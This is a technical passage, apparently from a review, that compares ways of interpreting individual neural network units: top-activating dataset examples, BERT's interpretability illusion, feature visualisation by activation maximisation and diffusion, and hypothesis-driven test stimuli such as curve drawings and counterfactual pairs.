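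Some recent work does not test prediction on unseen images. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (2026), one copy of a model describes a unit from five of the unit's top 20 images, and another copy tries to pick that description from a set of five. The second copy sees the same five images, so success shows that the description fits them better than descriptions of other units do, but not that it would fit any other image. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026), a study of neurons in monkeys, instead tests its descriptions on newly generated images.

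### Features that occur together and triggers that are missing

Better scoring cannot separate features that always appear together. If skis and snow appear only together in the photographs, a weight of 2.6 on skis predicts the same activations as weights of 1.3 on skis and 1.3 on snow. More photographs of the same kind won't help. Network Dissection can often distinguish a bird from the branch it sits on, because they occupy different pixels, but it can't distinguish a crosswalk from its stripes, because they occupy the same ones.

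A defender of natural images can answer that if the two features always appear together, it makes no difference which one we say the unit detects, since both descriptions predict its responses equally well. This is true as long as the domain stays the same. In a ski shop, where there are skis but no snow, the two descriptions predict different responses, and we can't use the old photographs to choose between them.

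A collection of natural images may not contain a unit's rare triggers. Räuker and colleagues point out that all methods based on datasets are limited by the variety of the examples and the quality of the labels. If a trigger appears in one photograph in a million, a random collection of 50,000 has about a 95% chance of not containing it. A network that processes 100 million photographs will still encounter it about 100 times. A defender of natural images can reply that such a trigger hardly affects the unit's average behaviour, but how much those encounters matter depends on whether the resulting error is, for example, a mislabelled holiday photo or a car's failure to detect a pedestrian.

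Even triggers that are present in the test images can go unnoticed. Unit 136 supports Nguyen and colleagues' warning about the top nine images, because snow fills the top of its list and the dogs come lower down. Sampling images from each interval of activation reveals the dogs, but it can still miss rare triggers. If a trigger accounts for 5% of the images in an interval, a random sample of ten will miss it about 60% of the time.

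### Unit 221 in four collections of text

The clearest test of how much top examples depend on the dataset was done with sentences instead of images. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied BERT, a language model whose final layer represents a sentence as 768 numbers, each the activation of one unit. They ran the same unaltered model on 624,712 sentences from four collections: questions from Quora, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random selection from Wikipedia, and sentences from online novels.

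The Quora questions that activated unit 221 most were about the meaning of songs, which suggested that the unit detects song titles. In the question-answering passages, its top sentences described historical events and began with dates, such as 15 September 1940. In the novels, its top sentences described people taking things out of pockets and briefcases. Any one of these collections would have supported a confident label, but the three labels have nothing obvious in common.

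To find out how common this was, the researchers examined sets of ten sentences. Some sets contained the sentences that most activated one of 25 randomly chosen units. Others contained the sentences that most activated one of 33 random directions, each a random weighted sum of all 768 units. Another 29 sets contained random sentences. Two annotators looked for a pattern in each set, knowing which collection it came from but not whether the sentences were top-activating or random.

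| Sets of ten sentences | Both annotators found a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top sentences for a unit | 80% | 12% | 8% |
| Top sentences for a random direction | 82% | 0% | 18% |
| Random sentences | 14% | 48% | 38% |

The patterns in the top sentences were mostly real, in the sense that random sets of sentences rarely contained them. But they were not evidence that the unit had a special role, because random directions produced them just as often. The patterns also did not carry over between collections, and the researchers counted an average of about 2.5 distinct patterns per unit.

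They trace the illusion to three causes, mainly the way BERT arranges sentences. If the 768 numbers are treated as coordinates, each sentence is a point in space, and sentences with similar meanings lie close together. Ranking sentences by one unit's activation picks out the points furthest in one direction. Those points often come from the same neighbourhood, so they share a topic even if the direction itself has nothing to do with that topic. The distances among top sentences support this explanation. They resembled the distances between close neighbours more when annotators had found a pattern than when they had not, although the resemblance was weak in both cases.

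The four datasets also occupy such different regions of the space that a simple classifier could usually tell which one a sentence came from. The furthest neighbourhood in a given direction therefore contains different topics in each dataset. The remaining cause is that the annotators may sometimes have seen patterns that weren't there. One reported 27 patterns in 30 sets, while another reported 23 in 40.

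Some of BERT's units do track something general. For about 27% of pairs of a unit and a word, the word became steadily more or less frequent within the novels as the unit's activation rose. This held in all four collections at once for only 1.9% of pairs, but that is still far more than chance would produce.

The result may not hold for images. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* claimed that random combinations of units are as meaningful as single units. Bau and colleagues tested this by replacing the 256 units in one layer of AlexNet with 256 random mixtures that kept all the information. Network Dissection then found 80% fewer distinct concepts, so the original units matched concepts better than random mixtures did, which did not appear to be true of BERT's units. The difference may be partly due to the method. An annotator needs only to find something that a few of ten sentences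 share, whereas Network Dissection requires a unit's activations to match the position of a concept across a whole labelled dataset. People who look only at the top images could be misled as easily as the annotators who read BERT's sentences.

### Using several datasets

Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing every interpretation on several datasets. A second dataset would have exposed the mistake about song titles. Using several also lets researchers distinguish patterns that hold generally from those that hold in only one kind of material. For image networks, the datasets could be street scenes, medical scans, satellite pictures and drawings.

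However, the collections have to stay separate. When the researchers compared a unit's ten highest activations in one collection with those in another, the two ranges overlapped in only 38% of cases. In the other 62%, every top sentence from one collection had a higher activation than every top sentence from the other. A combined top ten would then have come entirely from one collection, and the reader would have seen one tidy pattern.

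More datasets can show that a label is too narrow without showing what the right label is. After three collections, unit 221 had three descriptions and no explanation of what connected them, and a fourth or fifth collection might have added more descriptions. More collections also can't separate a bird from its branch if the bird sits on a branch in all of them. To find out whether the bird or the branch excites the unit, someone has to find or make a picture of the bird in flight.

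## The view that preferred images should be synthesised

A researcher who tests a unit with a picture of a bird in flight must already suspect that the unit responds to the branch rather than the bird. Those who favour synthetic images want a method that works without a prior hypothesis. They start with a picture of random noise, change it slightly in whatever way raises the unit's activation, and repeat this hundreds of times. Researchers call this activation maximisation, or feature visualisation when they add constraints to make the resulting picture readable to people.

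The search can produce images that no dataset contains. It can also show a feature without the things that usually appear with it. If only the bird raises the activation, no step of the search adds a branch. *Feature Visualization* (2017) gives this as a main reason for using the method, since it separates what causes a response from what merely occurs with the cause. If the unit responds to both the bird and the branch, both should appear.

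Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2023), in *DiG-IN*, applied the idea to a unit in ResNet-50 that contributes to the network's recognition of fiddler crabs. They altered a photograph of a crab on sand to raise the unit's activation, which made the sand more prominent. When they altered it to lower the activation, the sand disappeared. The network's confidence in the fiddler crab label changed greatly, although the crab hardly changed. The sand clearly affects this unit's activation. The experiment doesn't show that the crab is irrelevant, because the method penalised changes to the crab.

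### The algorithm

The search looks for the picture $x$ that maximises

$$a(x) - c\,R(x)$$

Here $a(x)$ is the activation, $R(x)$ is a penalty that is large for pictures the researcher considers unnatural, and $c$ sets how much the penalty counts. An artificial network is a chain of known calculations, so a computer can work out how quickly the activation rises or falls as each of the picture's 150,528 values changes. The list of these rates is the gradient, written $\nabla a(x)$. The search then has four steps:

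1. Start with a random picture $x_0$.
2. Calculate the gradients of the activation and the penalty for the current picture $x_t$.
3. Move every value a small distance $\varepsilon$ times its gradient: $x_{t+1} = x_t + \varepsilon\,[\nabla a(x_t) - c\,\nabla R(x_t)]$.
4. Repeat until the activation reaches a chosen level or a set number of steps is complete.

Engineers train networks with nearly the same calculation, but there the weights change and the pictures stay fixed.

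A picture that excites one unit strongly may excite another even more. For example, Nguyen and colleagues say that a picture synthesised for the "hartebeest" output unit is likely to excite the unit for "impala", a similar antelope, as well. They suggest maximising a unit's activation relative to the others in its layer, so that the picture shows what is distinctive about that unit. *Feature Visualization* reports that the easiest way to raise a class's relative activation is often to suppress the other classes, and that pictures made by maximising relative activation were of poorer quality than those made by maximising the activation itself.

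### Why an unconstrained search produces noise

With no penalty ($c = 0$), the result usually looks like coloured static. Nguyen and colleagues show one such picture that a version of AlexNet classifies as a bell pepper, although no person would recognise it as one.

A simple unit shows how this can happen. Suppose the image's 150,528 values each run from 0 to 1, and the unit multiplies each one by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01 and adds up the results. Changing every value by 0.01, in whichever direction raises the activation, adds 150,528 × 0.01 × 0.01, or about 15, and nobody would notice the difference. Turning a patch of 20 × 20 pixels from black to white is easy to see, but it changes only 1,200 values and adds at most 12, when all their weights are positive.

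The layout of the network also contributes to the noise. Many layers process the picture in small windows, moving the window by more than one pixel at a time. If the window is three pixels wide and moves two pixels at a time, neighbouring windows overlap on every second pixel. Some pixels then belong to four windows, some to two and others to one, so the gradient has a checkerboard pattern. *Feature Visualization* describes this as an important part of the explanation for noise that nobody fully understands.

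These pictures are closely related to adversarial images, which are altered, often imperceptibly, to make a network respond wrongly. If the search starts from a photograph of a school bus, it can end at an almost identical picture that the network labels "ostrich". The noise is a real trigger, but it is unhelpful to anyone who wants recognisable pictures, and most research on feature visualisation has been about removing it.

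### From smoothness penalties to image generators

Smoothness penalties discourage differences between neighbouring pixels. The usual measure, total variation, adds up the sizes of these differences. In a 10 × 10 picture, a checkerboard of black and white pixels has a total variation of 180, while a picture whose left half is black and right half is white has a total variation of 10. The penalty suppresses static much more than simple shapes. But it also penalises real edges and fine textures, so the picture synthesised for a unit that responds to fur or mesh may be blurred.

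The computer can also move, rotate or rescale the picture slightly at random before each step, so that the search favours pictures that keep their effect under these changes. A picture of a bird still works when it moves by one pixel, but a checkerboard that depends on exact alignment does not. Researchers still use these older constraints. For example, *SALVE* (2025) combines total variation, a penalty on large pixel values and random transformations to visualise directions learned by a sparse autoencoder.

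A third approach changes how the picture is represented. Any picture is a sum of waves, from broad ones that span the whole image to fine ones a few pixels wide. Each wave has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which determines where its crests lie. If the search adjusts waves instead of pixels, and the waves are scaled so that broad ones change more easily, it tends to build large shapes first. Fine detail can still form when the gradient consistently points towards it. Unlike a penalty, this approach leaves the best possible picture the same and changes only which of the many local peaks the search is likely to reach.

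That worked well on older networks and poorly on newer ones. In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) found that for a vision transformer, a more recent type of network, the pictures had far more fine detail than photographs. To fix this, their method, MACO, holds the magnitude of every wave at its average in a large photograph collection, so the search can change only the phases, which matter more for how people recognise objects. It needs no penalty and only two random changes, cropping and added noise.

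Fel and colleagues made pictures for 500 output classes of a network and showed them to six other classifiers. For ResNetV2, these classifiers recognised the intended class in 82–97% of the MACO pictures, against 20–64% of those from the earlier wave-based method. Fel and colleagues also asked 174 people to predict which of two partly covered versions of a photograph would excite a unit more. People who had seen MACO pictures did better than those who had seen the earlier kind. The latter group did not do significantly better than people who had seen no pictures. All the units were output units, which stand for named classes, so the study does not show how well MACO works for units deeper inside a network.

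The fixed magnitudes also exclude some pictures. A regular pattern of parallel stripes concentrates its strength in very few waves, so MACO cannot produce it, even for a unit that responds to nothing else. *Feature Accentuation* (2024) starts from a photograph and exaggerates what the unit responds to in it. The paper judged MACO too restrictive for this purpose, even with magnitudes taken from the photograph. *VITAL* (2025) instead matches the distribution of features in the synthetic picture to that in real images. Its pictures did better in two user studies, though some look like paintings.

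An even stronger constraint is a trained image generator, a network $G$ that turns a short list of numbers, the code $h$, into a picture. Nguyen and colleagues describe one that was trained on photographs and uses codes of 4,096 numbers. The search adjusts the code instead of the pixels to maximise $a(G(h)) - c\,R(h)$. One step can change the shape of a whole object, and the search can only reach pictures that the generator can produce. The results are far more realistic, but those from the first such method varied little and resembled the unit's top nine photographs.

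Diffusion models produce the most realistic pictures. They learn to remove noise from images, and make a new picture by starting with pure noise and cleaning it up in many steps, usually guided by a text description. Augustin and colleagues calculate the gradient of a unit's activation through all these steps and use it to adjust both the initial noise and the numerical form of the text. They compared four units that all seemed to respond to water. Each responded strongly to its own kind of water and only weakly to the pictures made for the other three. Top-activating photographs still influence this search, because another model lists the objects in them and the search begins from one of those objects.

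The choice of unit can matter as much as the constraint. In *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features*, Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2025) used MACO to make pictures that excite the six units contributing most to a network's decision. ResNet-50 assigned 92% of its pictures to the class it had originally predicted, but a vision transformer did so for only 11%. When they used directions from a sparse autoencoder instead of the transformer's own units, the figure rose to 99%.

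### What one optimum hides

Suppose a unit receives two inputs, each between 0 and 1, and its activation is

$$a = \max(x_1,\ 0.9\,x_2)$$

Let $x_1$ be the amount of clock in the picture and $x_2$ the amount of bicycle wheel. Either input alone can excite the unit strongly, so it has two triggers.

At (0.2, 0.1), the activation is 0.2 and comes entirely from $x_1$. A small change in $x_2$ makes no difference, so a search that starts there raises only $x_1$ and ends at (1, 0.1) with an activation of 1. At (0.1, 0.5), the activation is 0.45 and comes entirely from $x_2$, so a search that starts there ends at (0.1, 1) with an activation of 0.9. It stays there because raising $x_1$ has no effect until $x_1$ passes 0.9.

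A researcher who keeps only the synthesised image with the highest activation gets a picture of a clock. That picture does not show that a wheel alone would produce nine-tenths of the activation. Running the search longer, or proving that it has found the global maximum, would not help, because the global maximum is a clock. The top-activating photographs could be more informative, since wheels might well appear a little further down the list.

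One remedy is to start the search from several places. If the starting points are spread evenly over all values of $x_1$ and $x_2$, 45% of them lead to the wheel, and five searches have about a 5% chance of all missing it. But Nguyen and colleagues report that searches started from different random pictures often lead to similar results. We should expect this if all random noise looks much the same to the network, so that every search in effect starts near (0.2, 0.1).

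In 2016, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune therefore made their starting points from photographs, a method they called multifaceted feature visualisation. They sorted the training images into groups of similar pictures, averaged each group, and started one search from each average. An average of wheel photographs could serve as the starting point (0.1, 0.5). The photographs need not excite the unit strongly, but the collection must include some close enough to the second trigger for the search to climb towards it.

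Another remedy is to synthesise several pictures at once and reward differences between them. *Feature Visualization* does this by recording which channels tend to be active together in each picture and penalising pictures with similar records. For one unit, a single search had produced a picture with eyes and downward curves, which suggested that the unit responds to the tops of dogs' heads. The varied set included pictures without eyes and one with upward curves, so fur seemed a better description. Photographs supported this, including one of a spoon that resembled dog fur in colour and texture. The same method produced cats, foxes and cars for the polysemantic unit 4e:55.

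The reward for difference can also mislead. Suppose we synthesise two pictures for the clock-and-wheel unit and maximise the sum of their activations plus $\lambda$ times the squared distance between them. Three outcomes are worth comparing:

| Pair of pictures | Sum of activations | Squared distance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock; clock | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Clock; clock with wheel | 2 | 1 | 2 + λ |
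| Clock; wheel | 1.9 | 2 | 1.9 + 2λ |

The pair that reveals both triggers scores highest only if $\lambda$ exceeds 0.1. With a smaller reward, the search adds a wheel to the second clock, where the wheel contributes nothing to the activation. *Feature Visualization* likewise warns that the pressure to make images different can introduce unrelated features, such as eyes.

In *Sampling the "Inverse Set" of a Neuron*, Hada and Carreira-Perpiñán (2020) define a unit's inverse set as all the natural-looking pictures whose activation lies between two chosen values, $z_1$ and $z_2$. They sample this set instead of looking for a maximum. They first use an image generator to make ten pictures as different from one another as possible, stopping once all ten are in the range. They then take further steps that keep the pictures in the range but push new ones away from earlier ones, until they have 500.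 They measure difference with the early layers of a classifier because distances between raw pixels are too sensitive to trivial changes.

For the clock-and-wheel unit, the range from 0.8 to 0.9 includes both pure clocks and pure wheels, so a widely spread sample should show both, but no sample from 0.95 to 1 can include a pure wheel. Hada and Carreira-Perpiñán found that the range also mattered for a real unit in the AlexNet variant, which was already known to respond to faces. At activations of 170 to 200, most of the pictures were human faces, while at 260 to 300 they were dog faces. Searching only for the maximum would probably have produced dogs and led to too narrow a label.

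A sample of synthesised images still can't prove that a range contains nothing else. The algorithm does not sample images at random, so the $3/n$ limit does not apply, and a trigger that the generator cannot produce will never appear. Even a complete set of peaks would not show how the unit combines its inputs. Whether we can work that out depends on what else is known about its wiring.

### The price of a readable picture

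*Feature Visualization* places these methods on a scale from unconstrained search, which produces noise, to the dataset itself, where every picture is real but certain features usually appear together. Stronger constraints move the search towards the dataset and bring back some of the problem synthesis was meant to solve. For example, a generator trained on photographs of birds on branches may draw the branch whether or not the unit responds to it.

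Fel and colleagues measured part of this trade-off for a vision transformer. When they removed MACO's random cropping and noise one after the other, the average activation rose from 5.05 to 8.18 and then to 11.7, while the pictures moved further from real images of the class. They also acknowledge that a picture may need to depart from natural statistics to reveal what a network has learned, including its mistakes.

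Two pictures can look quite different and excite a unit about equally. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, showed this with a diffusion model guided by both a unit's activation and a fixed text description. As they made the pictures match the text more closely, the subject changed considerably, but the activation stayed between about 16 and 18. Someone who saw only one of these pictures could think the unit detects something that actually came from the text. A generator's built-in preferences can mislead in the same way, and they are harder to notice because nobody wrote them down.

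### A distribution instead of a single picture

Zhou and colleagues turn the trade-off into an explicit problem. Let $p(x)$ be the probability of picture $x$ among natural images. They look for another distribution, $q(x)$, that stays as close to $p$ as possible while its pictures have an average activation of at least $m$. They measure closeness with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is the average of $\log\,(q(x)/p(x))$ over pictures drawn from $q$, and is zero when the two distributions are the same. The solution is

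$$q(x) = \frac{p(x)\,e^{\beta a(x)}}{Z}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one and $\beta$ depends on the required activation. At $\beta = 0$ the pictures are ordinary natural images. As $\beta$ grows, pictures with high activations become more likely, but improbable pictures still start at a disadvantage.

Suppose 90% of pictures give a clock unit an activation of 0, 9.9% show clocks and give 3, and 0.1% show concentric rings and give 5. The formula then produces these mixtures:

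| β | Other pictures | Clocks | Rings | Average activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.30 |
| 1 | 29.6% | 65.5% | 4.9% | 2.21 |
| 2 | 1.4% | 63.5% | 35.0% | 3.66 |
| 3 | 0.02% | 19.7% | 80.3% | 4.60 |

Ordinary activation maximisation would show only the rings. Keeping every picture above a fixed activation is no better, because a small change in the threshold can alter the result completely, from 99% clocks at 2.9 to only rings at 3.1. The change in the table is gradual, and someone who looks at several values of $\beta$ will see both triggers. Zhou and colleagues also prove that, for the same average activation, their mixture is never further from natural images than the one produced by a threshold.

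Their analysis shows that maximising $a(x) - cR(x)$, where $R$ is an ordinary penalty, is the same as finding the most probable picture in a distribution proportional to $e^{a(x) - cR(x)}$. The penalty thus acts as a rough substitute for knowledge of natural images. The most probable picture may also be unlike almost all pictures drawn from that distribution. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 1,000 tosses is 1,000 heads, but a typical sequence has about 600.

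Nobody knows $p(x)$, so Zhou and colleagues approximate it with a diffusion model. At each step, the model predicts the finished picture from the noisy one. The method then changes the noisy picture slightly, in the direction that makes the predicted picture excite the unit more. It doesn't need text descriptions, which can express only things that have names.

The test used 100 directions learned from DINOv3, a recent image network, with each competing method adjusted to reach similar activations. Four people rated how clearly each set of four pictures conveyed a shared idea, on a scale from 1 to 4, without knowing which method had made them. The new method averaged 2.92, MACO 1.92, and DiffExplainer, which searches for a text prompt, 1.95. Two language models gave similar ratings. The new method led clearly on one automatic measure of image quality but barely beat DiffExplainer on another,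 6.78 to 6.75.

This is good evidence that the pictures are easier to read, but weaker evidence that people read them correctly, since raters judged clarity and did not use the pictures to predict activations. A diffusion model can draw a clear picture of something the unit does not detect. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their method may favour natural-looking pictures and miss unnatural ones that matter to the network. The formula shows how this can happen. If the diffusion model gives concentric rings a probability of zero, multiplying by $e^{5\beta}$ still gives zero, however large $\beta$ is. The method also takes more time and memory than ordinary activation maximisation.

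### Searching without gradients

Nobody can calculate a gradient for a living neuron, because its wiring and connection strengths are unknown. Experimenters could estimate one by changing each number in a code separately and measuring the effect. At two pictures a second, a single step would take about 34 minutes for a code of 4,096 numbers and about 21 hours for raw pixels.

They can instead use a form of artificial evolution. This is a closed-loop experiment, in which the neuron's responses determine which pictures it is shown next:

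1. A computer creates a population of, say, 40 random codes, and an image generator turns each into a picture.
2. The animal sees the pictures one by one while an electrode records the neuron. The firing rate shortly after each picture appears is the score of its code.
3. The computer keeps the best codes and makes new ones by combining parts of two high-scoring codes and adding small random changes.
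4. The generator draws the new population, and the cycle repeats, perhaps for 100 generations.

At two pictures a second, 4,000 presentations would take about 33 minutes, roughly as long as estimating one gradient step. The generator makes this possible because random changes to a code usually produce another coherent picture, while random changes to pixels mostly produce static. The generator also limits the experiment to pictures it can produce, as it does in experiments on artificial networks.

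A search that uses a population can still miss triggers, even the strongest. Suppose a neuron followed the rule $\max(x_1,\ 0.9\,x_2)$ and the first generation included codes at (0.2, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.5). The second code scores 0.45 and the first only 0.2, so the second leaves more descendants. After a few generations every picture may contain a wheel, and the experiment will end with a response near 0.9 without ever showing a clock. Separate runs with different starting populations make this less likely, but each extra run uses limited recording time.

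A living neuron's response to the same picture also varies, so a burst of impulses unrelated to the picture can give a poor code a high score and many descendants. Showing each picture several times would reduce these errors, but would leave time for fewer codes or generations. The best score of a generation is also likely to be too high, because a code is more likely to rank first when chance has raised its score. To find out how strongly the final picture excites the neuron, experimenters have to show it again and compare the new responses with those to photographs shown in the same session.

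## The view that stimuli should be built to test a hypothesis

Researchers who favour targeted stimuli start with a hypothesis about what the unit detects, work out which images would disprove it, and make those images, rather than relying on whatever random photographs or automatic searches turn up. Nobody can check every possible image, but a few well-chosen ones can rule out the most plausible rival explanations.

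Suppose we guess that a unit detects clocks, and the main rival guess is that it detects any round object of the right size. Another hundred round clocks would not help us choose between these guesses, because we would expect a strong response under either one. A plate would help, because it is round but not a clock. If a plate has a 2% chance of strongly exciting a clock detector and a 95% chance of strongly exciting a detector of round objects, then a strong response to a single plate multiplies the odds in favour of round objects by 0.95/0.02, or about 48. A weak response multiplies the odds in favour of clocks by 0.98/0.05, or about 20.

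A test image is useful when two hypotheses about a unit predict different responses to it. If the unit might detect either clocks or round objects, a square clock works as well as a plate, since a clock detector should respond only to the clock and a detector of round objects only to the plate. Random sampling produces such images slowly. If one photograph in a thousand shows a plate from above, a random sample needs about 3,000 photographs to have a 95% chance of including one.

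### The curve detectors of InceptionV1

The unit with all the clocks among its top-activating images is 3b:379, one of ten curve units in layer 3b of InceptionV1. Researchers chose to study these units partly because curves are easy to draw, which let them control the stimuli exactly. They divided "this unit detects curves" into four claims that could each be false independently. Three resemble the claims about the clock unit: the curve itself causes the response (causality), the unit responds to a wide variety of curves (generality), and it has no meaningful second function (purity). The fourth is that the curve units together cover every orientation (family).

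They began with more than 800 photographs, drawn in equal numbers from each range of activation so that strong responses did not dominate. One of the researchers sorted them by hand, without seeing their activations, into four groups: a curve close to the unit's preferred orientation, an imperfect curve (too flat, say, or with a corner in it), a curve more than 45 degrees off, and no curve. Hiding the activations matters because someone who knows that an image scored high may see a curve that isn't there.

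The groups separated well, with clear curves activating the unit strongly and imperfect curves activating it weakly. Curves more than 45 degrees from the unit's preferred orientation tended to inhibit it. But many images he had labeled "no curve" also excited the unit. When the researchers traced those responses to units in the previous layer, they found faint curves that he had missed. By then he had looked at so many curves that he was seeing afterimages and could no longer trust what he saw.

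The researchers concluded that in these cases the unit detects curves better than a person does. That may be true, but if every unexplained response counts as a curve that nobody noticed, no photograph can count against the hypothesis. They could have asked someone else to look for curves in those images, mixed with similar images that did not excite the unit.

The rarity of strong responses causes another problem. The unit is active in only about 11% of cases, and usually weakly. To measure how much the curves matter, the researchers estimated the share of the unit's total activation that comes from them:

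$$\text{share} = \frac{\sum_{x\,\in\,\text{curves}} a(x)}{\sum_{x} a(x)}$$

This gives strong responses more weight than a simple count does. Suppose that out of 1,000 images, 890 produce no activation, 100 produce an activation of 50 each, and 10 produce 800 each. The ten strongest are 1% of the images but account for 8,000 of the total activation of 13,000, or 62%.

For 3b:379, curves and imperfect curves contributed 55%. The researchers attribute the rest to labelling errors and to noisy images that make the unit misfire, but the photographs alone cannot rule out a second trigger. They also do not show that the unit responds to all curves. In the labelled sample, clear curves went with strong activations, but strong responses were far more common in that sample than in the whole photograph collection. When the researchers scaled the results up to the whole collection, most images classed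 as curves excited the unit weakly or not at all. They attribute this at least partly to labelling errors and to the rarity of curves. The evidence that the unit responds to curves in general therefore comes mainly from drawings.

### Drawing the stimuli

A tuning curve shows how a unit's activation changes as one property of the stimulus varies. The researchers first made tuning curves by rotating photographs. Each unit's activation formed a bell shape around its preferred orientation, and as one unit's response faded, another's grew. Together, the units covered the circle of orientations unevenly, with two large gaps and some smaller ones. Units that respond to two separate orientations help to fill these gaps.

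Rotation changes only one property, so the researchers then drew curves from scratch and varied orientation and curvature together. The best drawings produced activations up to 24 standard deviations above the average for photographs. A bare arc has no dial, hands or numerals, so it is hard to see what besides the curve could be exciting the unit. Changing the colour or filling in the shape made little difference.

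The unit responded to a wider range of orientations when the arc was tighter. This fits the hypothesis, because a tight arc turns through more directions than a gentle one, and a full circle turns through all of them. The unit also responded partially to straight edges in a narrow band of orientations. This could fit the hypothesis too, since a straight edge is a curve with an infinite radius, but it also suggested a rival hypothesis that the unit may respond to many shapes that have a line at the right slant.

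To test this, the researchers drew angles, each with two straight lines meeting at a corner. The unit responded when either line had the right slant, and most strongly when both lines together came closest to its preferred curve. The researchers then rounded the corner in steps until the angle became an arc, and the strongest response rose with every step. If only a line at the right slant mattered, rounding the corner should have made little difference, so the test rules out that explanation. The researchers acknowledge, however, that they couldn't draw every possible shape.

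Barely perceptible changes to the orientation or curvature of the drawings could also shift the activation by several standard deviations. A tuning curve is reliable between two tested stimuli only if the activation there is close to the activation at those stimuli, and here it sometimes wasn't. The researchers varied only these two properties, so they suspect that there are worse cases among changes to individual pixels. Their drawings support the claim that 3b:379 usually responds to curves of a certain orientation, with exceptions that no person would predict from looking at the picture.

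Drawings can also suggest the wrong label. In the next layer, unit 4a:406 looked like a detector of upward-facing curves with puzzling extra responses at two other angles. In photographs, it responds to the tops of cups and pans seen from an angle, so it is closer to a detector of tilted circles in three dimensions.

The researchers expected to spend a week on the curve units but spent months. They say they understood the basics at first glance and spent the extra time on details and doubts. Nobody could study each unit this way by hand in a network with thousands of units.

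### Simplifying an image until the response falls

Drawing curves works because a curve has few properties to vary. It is less clear what to vary for a neuron that responds to a toy tiger. The neuroscientist Keiji Tanaka and his colleagues developed a reduction method for such cases around 1990, while recording from the inferotemporal cortex of macaques, an area important for recognising objects.

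Researchers first showed a neuron many objects and chose the one that excited it most. They then simplified its image in steps, for instance by removing the colour, the texture or part of the outline. They kept each change that left the response as strong and undid any that weakened it. The simplest image that still produced the full response was their estimate of what the neuron detects.

Each step tries to disprove a hypothesis about what the neuron responds to. Someone who thinks that a neuron responds to a tiger's eyes has to give up the idea if the neuron still responds when the eyes are removed. The method also requires no list of properties in advance, only an image that the neuron responds to.

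However, the result can depend on the order of the steps. Let $r$, $h$ and $n$ be 1 if a picture shows a clock's rim, hands and numerals, and 0 if it does not, and suppose that

$$a = r \times \max(h, n)$$

The complete clock gives an activation of 1. If the experimenter removes the hands first, the activation stays at 1, so the hands seem irrelevant and the experimenter leaves them out. Removing the numerals as well drops the activation to 0, so the experimenter puts them back and concludes that the unit detects a rim with numerals. Someone who removed the numerals first would conclude that it detects a rim with hands. Both combinations do activate the unit, but neither experimenter would have discovered that it responds to a rim with either hands or numerals.

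Reduction is also limited to the features of the image it starts from. A reduction of InceptionV1's unit 4e:55 that started with a cat's face might end with whiskers and eyes, but it would never end with the front of a car.

### Pairs that differ in one property

A counterfactual pair is two images that differ only in the property under test. The difference between the unit's activations on the two images measures the effect of that property in that picture.

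Comparing pairs takes far fewer photographs than comparing separate groups. Suppose removing a clock's hands lowers the unit's activation by 2 on average, but activations vary between photographs with a standard deviation of 10. With $n$ photographs of clocks with hands and $n$ of other clocks without, the standard error of the estimated difference is $\sqrt{200/n}$. Reducing it to 0.5 takes 800 photographs in each group. If the experimenter instead erases the hands from the same photographs, the differences in lighting, background and clock cancel out. If the effect varies between photographs with a standard deviation of 1, four pairs give the same standard error of 0.5.

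An edit may change more than the property being tested. Erasing the hands may leave a smudge, and an image generator may alter the shading of the whole dial. A control edit, such as erasing a mark of the same size elsewhere on the dial, shows whether editing alone changes the activation. A single pair also tests the property in only one setting. In the rim example above, removing the hands has a large effect on a bare dial but none on a dial with numerals.

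Augustin and colleagues, who edited the sand around a fiddler crab to make it more or less prominent, also used edits to test whether a feature is enough on its own. They altered photographs of a fireboat and an alligator to increase the network's activation along a direction that an earlier study had linked to the label "great white shark". The surface of the water changed and the classifier's answer became "great white shark", although the boat and the alligator remained visible and no part of a shark appeared. A search produced these edits, so the hypothesis about water came from the result. Testing it properly would require changing only the water in new photographs and checking the response.

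### Checking labels on new images

Automated methods make such checks practical, but they differ in how strictly they test whether a label is wrong. *Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning* tests labels on newly collected photographs. It examines 64 units of a network trained to recognise ten kinds of scene. For each unit, it compares images that produce at least 80% of the unit's maximum activation with those that produce at most 20%. A method called concept induction then searches a hierarchy of about two million Wikipedia categories for a label that fits the first set and not the second.

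The labels seemed to fit almost perfectly. The researchers then searched Google Images for each label and showed the results to the network. These four labels fared very differently:

| Label | Fit to the original images | Share of the label's new images that activated the unit | Share of other new images that did |
|---|---|---|---|
| crosswalk | 0.994 | 89% | 29% |
| central reservation | 0.986 | 96% | 85% |
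| dishcloth, toaster | 0.999 | 16% | 39% |
| plank, casserole | 0.998 | 4% | 4% |

The fit score is the share of the original images that the label sorts correctly, so a useless label can score 0.998. If only 5 of 1,000 images excite a unit strongly, a label that fits none of the 1,000 still sorts 995 correctly. New images revealed mistakes that did not show up in this score.

The method counts a label as confirmed if at least 80% of its own images activate the unit, regardless of how many other images also do. Twenty labels passed, including "central reservation", although the unit also responded to 85% of the images for other labels. The researchers then used held-back images to test whether a label's own images tend to produce higher activations than the rest. Nineteen of the twenty labels passed, again including "central reservation". The researchers thus collected many potential counterexamples,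 but a label could pass even if many of them strongly activated the unit.

The reported figures for the crosswalk unit also contradict each other. Supposedly, 91% of the held-back crosswalk images reached 80% of its maximum, or 8.72, yet their median activation was 4.13. The percentages and medians for the other units are consistent if the researchers counted every image that activated a unit at all, but then "confirmed" means only that an image produced some activation, which is weaker than the word suggests.

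Image generators can replace the web search. In *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026) first discard units whose strongest activations do not stand out clearly from their typical ones. They group each remaining unit's top 20 images by similarity and choose two labels for each group, so a unit can have several labels. An image generator then makes pictures from each label. The activation rate is the share of these pictures that activate the unit more strongly than 99% of photographs do. For one unit, the rate was 98% for "curly dense coat" and 26% for "small round beards", so the second label was probably wrong even though it came from the unit's own top images.

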